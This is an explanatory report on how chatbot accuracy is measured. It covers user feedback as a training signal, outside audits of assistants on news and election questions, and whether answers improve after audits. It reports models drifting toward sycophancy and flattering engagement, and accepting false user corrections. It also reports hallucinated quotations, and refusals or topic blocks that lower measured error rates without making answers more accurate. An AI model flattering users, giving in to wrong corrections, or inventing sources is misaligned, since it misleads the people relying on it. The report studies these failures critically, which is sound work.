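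A model can keep a bad habit even when training no longer rewards it. In one experiment, researchers deleted every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could not earn any reward. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversations.

The project measured success by engagement, so even its best results are weak evidence of whether answers were true. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use. But a version that Meta had adapted for social chat before the launch scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the general-purpose model it came from. The drop shows that a model can get worse at answering questions as it becomes a better companion, but public reactions cannot have caused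 it, because the characters had not yet launched.

### Whether written feedback is more useful

Ratings and emojis don't show why a user reacted the way they did. A typed reply such as "no, the meeting is on Tuesday" may contain the correct answer as well as a complaint. Researchers disagree about how useful these replies are for improving a model.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the later turns, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

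Users' praise was an unreliable guide to quality. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than a random sample. When the researchers read examples, they found users congratulating the model for answering improper requests it should have refused. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise could therefore make it less safe.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o mini wrote two replacements, one from the original question alone and one from the question and the complaint. The researchers trained two small models on these replacements and scored the trained models on two sets of questions.

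Whether user complaints helped depended on the questions. After a small model called Vicuna was trained on WildChat conversations, its score on a set of short questions rose from 6.09 out of 10 to 6.38 with replacement answers written without the complaints, and to 6.86 with the complaints. On longer and more complex requests, measured on a different scale, its score started at 26.0 and rose to 28.0 without the complaints, but fell to 23.4 with them. One possible explanation is that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when a request is already clear.

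The researchers also tried ignoring the content of the feedback and training the models towards answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. The results were again mixed. Vicuna barely changed on the short questions and got worse on the long ones, while the other model, Mistral, improved in some tests. Complaints were also not a reliable guide to which conversations were most useful for training. On the harder questions, training on new answers to randomly chosen conversations worked at least as well as training on new answers to conversations that drew complaints.

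### The case that the tests were at fault

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback was useful and that the tests missed the improvement. Liu and colleagues had used AI systems to score the new answers. If those systems can't recognise an improved answer, useful feedback will look worthless.

To check this using answers with known faults, the researchers took 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from a strong OpenAI model. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, making 2,000 in total. One version reversed a cause and effect, one left out a crucial detail, one swapped a name or number for another, and one inverted a piece of logic. Gemini also wrote short, casual corrections like those a user might send.

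Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve each answer, once with the correction and once without. A third, stronger model checked whether they had fixed the fault. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

| Feedback | Model revising the answer | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
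| Simulated, on planted faults | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% |
| Simulated, on planted faults | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% |
| From real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| From real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped in every case. The researchers then tested whether an AI judge would prefer the improved answers. They took the real cases in which only the revision with feedback had addressed the complaint, and showed the judge both revisions without the complaint. For Gemini's revisions, the judge chose the repaired answer 34% of the time and the unrepaired one 63% of the time, and called the rest ties. For Qwen's, it chose the repaired answer 54% of the time.

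Style seems to be part of the reason. Revisions made without feedback contained relatively more changes to tone and layout, and fewer changes of substance, than revisions made with it. The judge may also miss the same kinds of errors as the model it was judging. In a separate test on planted faults, Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired answer 88% of the time when it could fix the original fault unaided, but 72% of the time when it needed the correction.

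The results on planted faults are more convincing than those on real conversations. When people checked a sample of the repairs by hand, agreement on Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) was 0.81 for planted faults but only 0.24 for real conversations. The 34% figure depends on knowing which answers had been repaired, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may come from faulty labels. For Gemini's revisions of answers with planted faults, the judge chose correctly 55% of the time, which is still poor when one of the two answers contains a known error.

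The check used on the real conversations measured whether a revision addressed the user's feedback, not whether the revision was correct. If a user wrongly insists that a drug is safe and the model gives in, the check could count this as a repair. A model trained to accept every correction would be sycophantic in a new way. The researchers removed feedback that expressed only personal taste, such as a request to make a recipe vegan, which left fewer than half of the messages. But a company still needs to check factual corrections before training on them.

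Don-Yehiya and colleagues also revised individual answers without retraining any model. They expect the benefits to carry over to training but didn't test this. A successful revision helps the person in that conversation, but doesn't by itself improve the answer the next person gets to the same question.

### A correction compared with a vote

The same study offers the most direct evidence on how much detail in feedback matters. In part of the experiment, the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong. This raised Gemini's repair rate by about 3 percentage points, compared with 9 for a full correction. For Qwen, the gains were 10 and 32 points. In both cases, the bare complaint helped roughly a third as much as the full correction. But when the fault was a reversed cause and effect, the bare complaint lowered Gemini's repair rate from 85% to 80%, perhaps because the model looked for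 the error in the wrong place.

A thumbs-down is less specific than even the label "wrong", because it could equally mean that the answer was rude, too long or an unwelcome refusal. A thumbs-up is even weaker evidence of accuracy, because a user who believes a wrong answer may be satisfied with it.

A correction can also be checked. If a user says that an assistant gave the wrong date for an election, the company can look up the date, fix the source and add the question to its tests. It can't check in the same way whether a user was right to like an answer. Votes can help a company learn about tone or find conversations worth examining, but the evidence from Meta and OpenAI gives little reason to treat approval as a measure of accuracy.

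### Using complaints as a test

More recently, OpenAI has described a way to use feedback without rewarding approval. To test *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a ChatGPT model released in March, it used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, with identifying details removed. The model's hallucination rate was 22.5% lower than that of earlier models with web search and 9.6% lower without it. OpenAI also said it had responded to complaints about preachy answers and unnecessary refusals, but gave no figures for those changes.

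OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported the same figure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced that newer models would replace GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT from 6 August.

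These numbers are more relevant to accuracy than a count of hearts. They show that complaints can help a company measure progress, but not that the complaints caused the progress. GPT-5.5 Instant improved even more on a separate set of medical, legal and financial questions, making 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor. A generally better model could explain both results. The percentages also don't include the starting number of errors, so a 37.3% reduction could mean a fall from 50 errors to about 31, or from 10 to about 6.

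The way a company selects the questions can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old model and a new one each get 90 out of 100 questions right, but fail on different questions. If users flag the old model's ten mistakes and the company tests both models on those ten, the old model scores zero and the new one scores ten, although neither is more accurate overall. Any test built mainly from an older model's failures will favor the newer model in the same way. Adding a random sample of ordinary conversations would show how much answers improved for other users.

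## How do outsiders audit an assistant, and what do they find?

Unlike users, who report the faults they happen to notice, auditors choose their questions in advance and rate every answer, so they can estimate how often an assistant fails on a particular kind of question.

### What outsiders can examine

An outsider can audit a model, a product or a company's governance.

| Audit of | A question it can answer | Access it needs | Main threat to independence |
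|---|---|---|---|
| The model | How often does it guess when it doesn't know? | A programming interface, which lets software send it prompts | The company may train for a test it has seen, or have business ties with the tester |
| The product | What does the free app tell people about an election? | An ordinary account | The company can suspend the account |
| Governance | Did managers follow the company's own release rules? | Internal documents, test results and staff | The company may choose what to show, and may pay the auditor |

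Once OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was public, anyone with a ChatGPT account could have measured how much it flattered users. But before the release, an outsider would have needed OpenAI's records or staff to learn that some expert testers felt uneasy about it.

Such access requires the company's consent or a legal power. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* that the head of Microsoft AI told the BBC there is now wide support for letting outside auditors inspect AI companies' systems. People who test only the public product see less, but they can publish their findings without the company's approval.

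### Choosing the questions

The October 2025 study by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public service broadcasters, is a good example of a product audit. It involved 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. The organisers started with questions that audiences had searched for and, without considering difficulty, kept the 30 on which the most broadcasters had published something an assistant could use. These included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?".

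The choice of questions strongly affects the result. Sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A list with more questions like the first would have made the same assistants look much worse.

Auditors looking for one particular fault choose their questions differently. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They started from 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each, they wrote a neutral question asking whether the event had happened and a leading question that assumed it had. One leading question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in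 fact shelled.

### Reaching the assistant

Auditors can use a programming interface to send thousands of prompts automatically, and they can often specify the exact model version. Testing the consumer app is slower, and NewsGuard's researchers entered their questions by hand. But most people use the app, and it may answer differently.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains why testing the bare model is not enough. Companies surround a model with filters and other software, so two services built on the same model can perform differently. Many assistants also remember details about each user. A test of the bare model could miss a filter that protects users of the app, or a web search that misleads them.

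The broadcasters used the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on their default settings, and started a new chat for each question. The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, because the broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled their journalism. Broadcasters that normally try to block AI companies from their sites also lifted those blocks during the test, so the assistants might have had more good material to draw on than in ordinary use.

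### Repeating the questions

Because answers vary at random, Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. That still leaves a lot of uncertainty, since an assistant that gets a question wrong 30% of the time will usually give two to ten wrong answers in 20 attempts.

Repeating questions can't make up for having few of them. The EBU study put each of its 30 questions to each assistant up to 23 times across languages and broadcasters. This gives good evidence about those 30 questions, but weaker evidence about news in general than the same number of different questions would. In the NPR test, each chatbot answered only 30 questions. A chatbot that got 75% of them right could easily have a true accuracy 15 points higher or lower, so the test is a poor basis for ranking chatbots with similar scores.

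Auditors can also find inconsistencies by repeating questions over time. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and rated their answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods about some of the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a few cases, the answers were clearly inconsistent.

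### Rating the answers

In the EBU study, 271 journalists rated answers without being told which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it attributed to the broadcaster opinions that were not in the broadcaster's reporting. For each, they could record no problem, some problem or a significant problem. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

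NPR checked whether each answer began by correcting the false story, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three was a "debunk", one that did none was a "complete fail", and any other was "muddled", which NPR also counted as a failure. When asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, which was not enough for a debunk.

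Even with clear rules, two careful people may rate the same answer differently. Auditors can measure this by having several people rate the same answers independently and reporting how often they agree. The raw percentage can overstate how consistent the raters are, because they will sometimes agree by chance.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes AI judges that the company adjusted until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. If the experts and the judges had each marked 30% of answers as faulty at random, they would still have agreed 58% of the time. On that assumption, 86% is two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. The remaining mistakes can also distort the measured fault rate. If a judge misclassified 14% of good answers and 14% of bad ones, a true rate of 30% would be measured as about 36%.

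The broadcasters briefed their journalists and gave them examples of significant and lesser problems. Coordinators then checked every significant problem the journalists flagged. This would have removed some false alarms, but it would not have caught problems they missed. The EBU's account of its methods does not mention a second, independent rating of each answer or give a figure for agreement between raters.

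### What the broadcasters found

The journalists rated 2,709 answers to the shared questions, and several hundred more to questions individual broadcasters added. Of the shared answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, or 81% counting minor problems. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
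|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raised the average problem rate considerably. The other three assistants together had a significant problem in about 34% of answers. All four had almost the same rate of accuracy problems, between 18% and 22%, so Gemini stood out mainly for its poor sourcing.

In one answer, Gemini treated a satirical Radio France segment as a serious source on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and gave the date of his death in the same answer. Perplexity invented or altered three quotations about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations.

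A single total for all four assistants would have hidden Gemini's sourcing problem. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says the company reports only totals because it sees false claims as an industry-wide problem and doesn't want to single out the worst performer. This makes it harder to press a particular company. NewsGuard has made exceptions. Euronews (2025) reported that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, the French company Mistral's rate of falsehoods was 37%, the same as a year earlier.

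The BBC had run an earlier test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among answers that BBC journalists rated, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. Sourcing improved in every assistant except Gemini, and the share of answers that blurred fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%. The share with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, with no improvement for ChatGPT or Perplexity.

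The comparison covers 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second. With samples of that size, the overall fall is probably too large to be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy problems could be. The BBC also used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which could have hidden some improvement. It had to choose the second set of questions further ahead, so they probably included fewer breaking stories, which are difficult for assistants. This could have exaggerated the improvement.

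The EBU (2025) said in its press release that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No further round appears to have followed. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's report on an EBU event in July 2026, still gave the October 2025 figures.

### What newer tests found

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put their 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories roughly three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the question about the monastery.

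NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which few audits do. It counted a search as a failure if all the relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked the false stories most of the time, but Bing's usually didn't.

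These results are encouraging, but NPR tested only in English and checked only the central claims. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes other audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement, and so subtly legitimised conspiracy theories.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses its *AA-Omniscience* test to study how often models guess when they lack the answer. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. The original test measured recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

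Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's November 2026 models, at their highest effort setting. These rates leave out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of all answers were wrong.

Suppose one model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines ten, while another answers 50 correctly, gets two wrong and declines 48. The first model has a rate of 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 15 of the 25 questions it didn't get right. The second has a rate of 4%, or two out of 50. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the first model scores higher, by 60 to 48. If a wrong answer loses three points, the second scores higher, by 44 to 30.

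Models can improve quickly on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which it tested in September, with no loss of accuracy. The November figure of 59% is not evidence that OpenAI's models then got worse, because Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy or were public and adding new ones.

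The figures are also a poor guide to how often an app's users see an invented fact, because an assistant that searches the web can look up facts its model can't supply, and most people ask easier questions.

### Why the error rates differ so much

Two more audits show how the choice of measure affects the result. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of how chatbots respond to false pro-China claims. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time and seven Chinese ones 53% of the time,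 mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

| Audit | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Common news questions | A significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| EBU | The same | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI's study | Elections | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |
| Bloomberg Government, on Forum AI's study | The same | Any factual error | Nearly 36% |
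| NPR | False stories spread by states | Anything short of a clear debunk | About 25% |
| Lin and Blachez | Pro-China false claims | Failure to debunk, including refusals | 24% (Western), 53% (Chinese) |
| Artificial Analysis | Difficult facts | A guess, among questions not answered correctly | 59% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Adding criteria raises the failure rate. If an answer has a 10% chance of failing each of five independent tests, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one. Longer answers also have more chances to go wrong. If an answer makes 20 claims and each is 98% likely to be correct, it has about a one-in-three chance of containing an error, even though the error rate per claim is only 2%.

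An audit's result also depends on whether it counts refusals as failures. The EBU quotes NewsGuard's finding that chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers that contained false information nearly doubled, to the 35% that Metaxa and Engler report. Quality therefore declined sharply if only false answers count as failures, but improved if refusals count too, because the combined rate fell from nearly half of answers to 35%.

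Language can change answers too. In NPR's English test, ChatGPT warned that figures for a Taiwanese petition against the president seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek about the petition in Mandarin, the chatbot cited Russian state media to support the claim that more than a third of Taiwanese people had signed it. These were different chatbots, so language may not explain the difference. But NPR also cites research in *Nature* that found models gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

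### Whether the questions are fair

Google told NPR that the questions in its test were "rare" and did not represent normal use. That is a good reason not to treat the test as an estimate of how often Gemini is wrong overall, but a weaker reason to dismiss the failures, because people are likely to ask about a false story while it is spreading. Auditors often need to seek out uncommon questions to learn how an assistant handles them.

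The objection applies much less to the EBU study, whose questions came from real searches and were not designed to trick the assistants. However, asking the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources was unusual and could have affected the sourcing results.

Google also objected that many "failed" answers had provided useful context and links. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, agreed that caveats were better than nothing, but doubted that one near the end of an answer was much of a defence. Auditors can make such disputes easier to judge by reporting muddled answers separately from complete failures.

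### Whether the auditors have a stake in the result

Publishers have an interest in finding fault with assistants, which use their work and may draw away their readers. The EBU report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. Because the assistants' names were hidden, the journalists couldn't favour one company, but they could still judge all four harshly. NewsGuard sells information about the reliability of news sources, so it may gain if people worry about chatbots repeating falsehoods. Ties to AI companies can also create a conflict of interest. Artificial Analysis, for example, ranks Google's models and launched a test in partnership with Google DeepMind.

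A result can be right even if the auditor has a conflict of interest. NPR took part in the EBU study and has the same interests as other publishers, yet it reported that chatbots handled propaganda better than search engines. Wack, an academic, tested some of the same chatbots as NewsGuard on similar claims and found a similar range of failure rates.

Publishing the questions and answers lets sceptics check the ratings. Full Fact includes its questions, model answers and full analysis in an appendix. But companies can then train their models on the published questions, deliberately or by accident. Artificial Analysis keeps many of its questions private for this reason, so outsiders have to trust it more. An auditor could publish some of its questions and keep the rest private for later rounds.

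### Keeping up with changing assistants

The EBU study appeared on 21 October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT that the broadcasters tested. Collecting the answers took less than three weeks, but rating and checking them took much longer.

Metaxa and Engler propose continuous monitoring, in which researchers ask assistants the same questions every day or week and keep the answers. Researchers can't go back and check what an assistant would have told voters last month, so they need to start recording before they know which answers will matter.

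The monitoring system AI Watchman sends models questions on hundreds of topics every week. In August 2025, its results suggested that GPT-4.1 had begun refusing more questions about Israel. A month later, while Texas was debating a law on abortion medication, GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion, then returned to normal within a week. A one-off audit could easily have missed the second change or mistaken it for the model's usual behaviour. The monitoring could not show what caused either change.

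Cost is a serious obstacle to continuous monitoring. Asking five assistants 300 questions 20 times each week would produce 30,000 answers, about ten times as many as 271 journalists rated in the EBU's whole study. Software can count refusals fairly easily, but judging accuracy at that scale would require AI judges, which make errors too. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and want foundations and universities to share the cost of a common system. Continuous monitoring also doesn't solve the problem of personalisation, because a new test account has none of a real user's history.

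### Permission to test and report flaws

Terms of service commonly forbid collecting an assistant's answers automatically or trying to get around its safeguards. Auditors may need to collect answers automatically to gather enough of them, and to try to get around the safeguards to find out whether they work. A company that objects can suspend their accounts or threaten to sue. Metaxa and Engler warn that some AI companies could use lawsuits to deter researchers, a tactic social media companies have already tried. They call for safe harbour laws, which would protect researchers who audit or monitor models.

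Companies could also offer this protection voluntarily. In 2024, a group led by the AI researcher Shayne Longpre proposed that companies promise not to sue or suspend people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A year later, Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for passing reports on to every company affected. They also wanted disclosure schemes to cover more than security bugs. A researcher who discovers that an assistant regularly gives dangerous medical advice can't report it through a scheme that accepts only security bugs.

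These proposals borrow from computer security, where researchers often report a flaw privately and give the company time to fix it before they publish. For an assistant, a useful report would include the exact prompts, the date, the version if known, the number of attempts, and how many went wrong. A single screenshot is easy to dismiss as a fluke. Reporting privately first has a drawback, because the company can fix the assistant's answers to the reported prompts and leave its answers to similar ones unchanged. The researcher therefore has to hold some prompts back to test whether the company has fixed the underlying fault.

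## Do answers improve after an audit?

Some answers improve after an audit, but often less than the headline figures suggest. Several groups have reported bad answers to companies and then repeated their questions. They found that the companies had corrected some of the reported answers and blocked many more questions. There is little evidence that audits made the remaining answers more accurate.

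Most of these re-tests took place in 2023 and 2024. Companies have since replaced the models, so the error rates are out of date. The study designs are still informative, because anyone who repeats an audit today has the same trouble separating the audit's effect from everything else the company changed.

### Corrections to reported answers

For *Generative AI and elections* (2023), the non-profit groups AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant later renamed Copilot, about elections in Switzerland and two German states. About a third of its answers contained factual errors. The groups asked some questions daily for three weeks, and the answers barely improved as the elections approached, so any later corrections were unlikely to be part of an existing trend.

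In early October 2023, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six questions that had produced bad answers. Microsoft's German branch replied that it had "corrected some of the answers the report cites", which is better evidence that the audit led to corrections than timing alone. The researchers then asked the six questions again, at least twice each, along with others they hadn't shared with Microsoft.

In the retest, Bing Chat gave the right polling figures for Bavaria in two answers. It also correctly described a scandal about an antisemitic leaflet, which it had earlier said was about the coronavirus. But it declined to discuss the politician involved when the researchers asked a question about the scandal that Microsoft hadn't seen. In the first test, it had recommended four channels on the messaging app Telegram for news about the Swiss elections, three of which were extremist or leaned that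 way. In the retest, it answered three German questions about Telegram with the same refusal in English, which suggests that Microsoft had simply blocked the topic.

Bing Chat still answered two of the six reported questions badly. When asked to explain corruption allegations against a politician, it invented a story in two of three attempts, and it gave wrong lists of Swiss candidates. The sample is far too small to estimate an error rate, but it shows that Microsoft could correct particular answers while the assistant continued to make things up.

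The audit also affected its re-test. In one run, Bing Chat repeatedly cited AlgorithmWatch's press release about Bing Chat's failings. Once auditors publish their findings, an assistant that searches the web can find them, so a better answer may come from those findings rather than from any change the company made.

### Fewer wrong answers, but also fewer answers

In March 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, put ten questions about the coming European Parliament elections to four assistants in ten languages. Half the questions were about procedure, such as how to register or vote by post. In *Are Chatbots Misinforming Us About the European Elections?* (2024), the group urged companies to have their assistants link to election authorities instead of answering such questions themselves.

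Democracy Reporting International published those findings on 11 April and repeated the procedural questions in late May. Its *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* reports that Copilot's wrong or partly wrong answers fell from 21 out of 50 in March to 11 out of 50 in May. Copilot's refusals rose from none to 20 over the same period, which may account for much of the drop.

| Copilot's responses to 50 questions | March 2024 | May 2024 |
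|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 29 | 19 |
| Wrong or partly wrong | 21 | 11 |
| Refused | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 42% | 37% |
| Acceptable minus wrong | 8 | 8 |

Among the answers Copilot gave, the share with errors fell by only five percentage points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers would have needed about 1,500 answers in each round to detect it reliably.

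Copilot gave ten fewer acceptable answers and ten fewer wrong ones, so its score did not change if an acceptable answer adds one point and a wrong one subtracts one. If a wrong answer subtracts three points, its score rose from −34 to −14. The larger penalty is reasonable for questions about voting, because someone given a wrong deadline may miss the election, while someone who gets no answer can look elsewhere.

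The refusals also changed which questions Copilot answered. It refused every question in English and Portuguese, and some in other languages with no clear pattern. Portuguese had been one of the two worst languages in March across the four assistants, so Copilot's average may have improved partly because it refused harder questions. A fairer comparison would use only the 30 questions it answered both times.

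Gemini refused all 50 questions in May. Google had said in response to the first study that it would restrict such answers, and Democracy Reporting International credits it with keeping that promise. But Gemini was already refusing every question in Spanish in March, and the researchers thought then that this might reflect an earlier decision by Google. Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* describes the limits as a policy Google rolled out in India, the United States, Britain and the EU. The audit may have led Google to apply this policy more thoroughly, but it probably wasn't why Google adopted it.

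ChatGPT still answered almost everything in May. Its GPT-4 version got 14 of the 50 questions wrong or partly wrong, and the newer GPT-4o got 12. The researchers saw little sign that OpenAI had responded, apart from a disclaimer beneath some answers. They argued that a company that knows about false answers and fails to act knowingly accepts their spread, so they changed "misinformation" to "disinformation" in their second title.

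### A larger re-test in Germany

Later in 2024, AlgorithmWatch used two German election dates for a before-and-after test. Thuringia and Saxony voted on 1 September, and Brandenburg three weeks later. The group told the companies about faults in answers on the first two elections, then looked for changes in answers on the third. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) gives the early findings, from 107,021 answers. By the end of September, AlgorithmWatch had collected 598,717 answers to 817 prompts.

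AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that Copilot blocked about 35% of questions in August and about 80% after the group reported its findings. AlgorithmWatch takes credit for this improvement in Copilot's safeguards.

A separate audit, AI Forensics' *Chatbots*, supports that claim. It found that Copilot blocked 90% of prompts about the 2024 European elections in English but only 28% in German. Microsoft already had a filter that worked fairly well in English, so after a report about German answers pointed to the gap, the company could have closed it within weeks.

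Still, Microsoft told AlgorithmWatch that it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems, so it might have strengthened the filter even without the audit. The questions also changed, because the second period concerned a different state. It is also unclear how widely the new safeguards applied. AlgorithmWatch gives about 80% as both the overall blocking rate and the rate for questions about election procedure, but says that Copilot blocked some prompts about parties or candidates only 2% of the time.

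AlgorithmWatch saw no such change at Google or OpenAI. A good re-test needs a comparison group, but these companies make a poor one because the researchers could test their models only through programming interfaces, which often lack the consumer app's filters. In an ordinary browser, Gemini already blocked election questions very effectively, so Google had little left to fix there. A new filter in ChatGPT's app might not have shown up in the test.

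Error rates can also change substantially for reasons other than an audit. Gemini's error rate through its programming interface rose from 45% before the first elections to 60% before the Brandenburg election, and telling Google about the errors is unlikely to have caused the increase. A fall of the same size would have been just as hard to interpret, though auditors would have been more tempted to attribute it to their work.

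AlgorithmWatch's manual analysis suggested that 5–10% of the answers Copilot did give had clear factual errors. Without a matching figure from before the report, this doesn't show whether those answers had become more accurate.

Microsoft also gave the group some usage data, which suggested that users made a few thousand election-related queries in the four days around each vote. The stronger filter may therefore have affected thousands of queries, although many could have come from people looking for the election results.

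### When a re-test finds no change

About 40 American election officials, AI experts and journalists rated 130 answers from five models in January 2024 for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* and judged 51% inaccurate. In mid-March, Proof News put the same questions to the same models and found 52% of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 again gave instructions for voting by text message, which isn't possible anywhere in the United States.

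Proof News concluded that the companies had failed to improve their models. That is true of what it tested, but like AlgorithmWatch, it used programming interfaces, so it could have missed fixes to the products most people used. Meta objected that Llama 2 was for developers, and that its consumer assistant had directed people to authoritative information when Proof News asked it the same questions.

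Two of the five models, Llama 2 and Mixtral, were also open models, which anyone can download and run. A company can release a better version, but the files people have already downloaded stay the same, so retesting the old version was unlikely to reveal a repair. Even so, Mixtral had the largest rise in inaccurate answers of the five. This may be random variation, because each model answered only 26 questions and one answer could shift its score by nearly four percentage points. The raters had also changed, from panels of experts to Proof News itself.

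A more direct request that summer did change Grok's answers. In August 2024, five American secretaries of state, who oversee elections in their states, wrote to Elon Musk after Grok wrongly told users that ballot deadlines had passed in several states. They asked that Grok direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by state election officials. Later that month, Grok began directing those users to Vote.gov, the federal government's voting site, instead.

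The letter probably caused the change, given the timing and how closely the change matched the request. The officials had more standing than most auditors, and they asked for something easy to add. But a link helps only the users who follow it, and it doesn't make the answer beneath it more accurate.

### Improvement without a warning

Answers can also improve a great deal when nobody seems to have told the company about a fault. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American non-profit States United, describes two rounds of questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In September and October 2025, 8.2% of ChatGPT's responses and 6.9% of Google's contained a verifiable error. In January and February 2026, States United found none in 402 responses.

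States United doesn't say it reported the first errors to either company, and it calls its study descriptive rather than causal. Newer models or better web searches are more likely explanations for the improvement. If auditors had sent OpenAI a list of errors in November, they could easily have concluded that the list caused it.

The two rounds also differed. The first covered three basic questions in six states: how to register, when the primary was, and when the general election was. The second covered more topics but only three of those states. Dates for the 2026 primaries may have been easier to find by January. To measure the improvement properly, the researchers would need to compare answers to the same questions in the same states.

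Google also changed its product partway through the second round. From about 2 February, it often replaced the written summary for an election question with a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses, or about a fifth, therefore contained almost no text that could be wrong. This change can't explain ChatGPT's fall to zero, because ChatGPT kept writing full answers.

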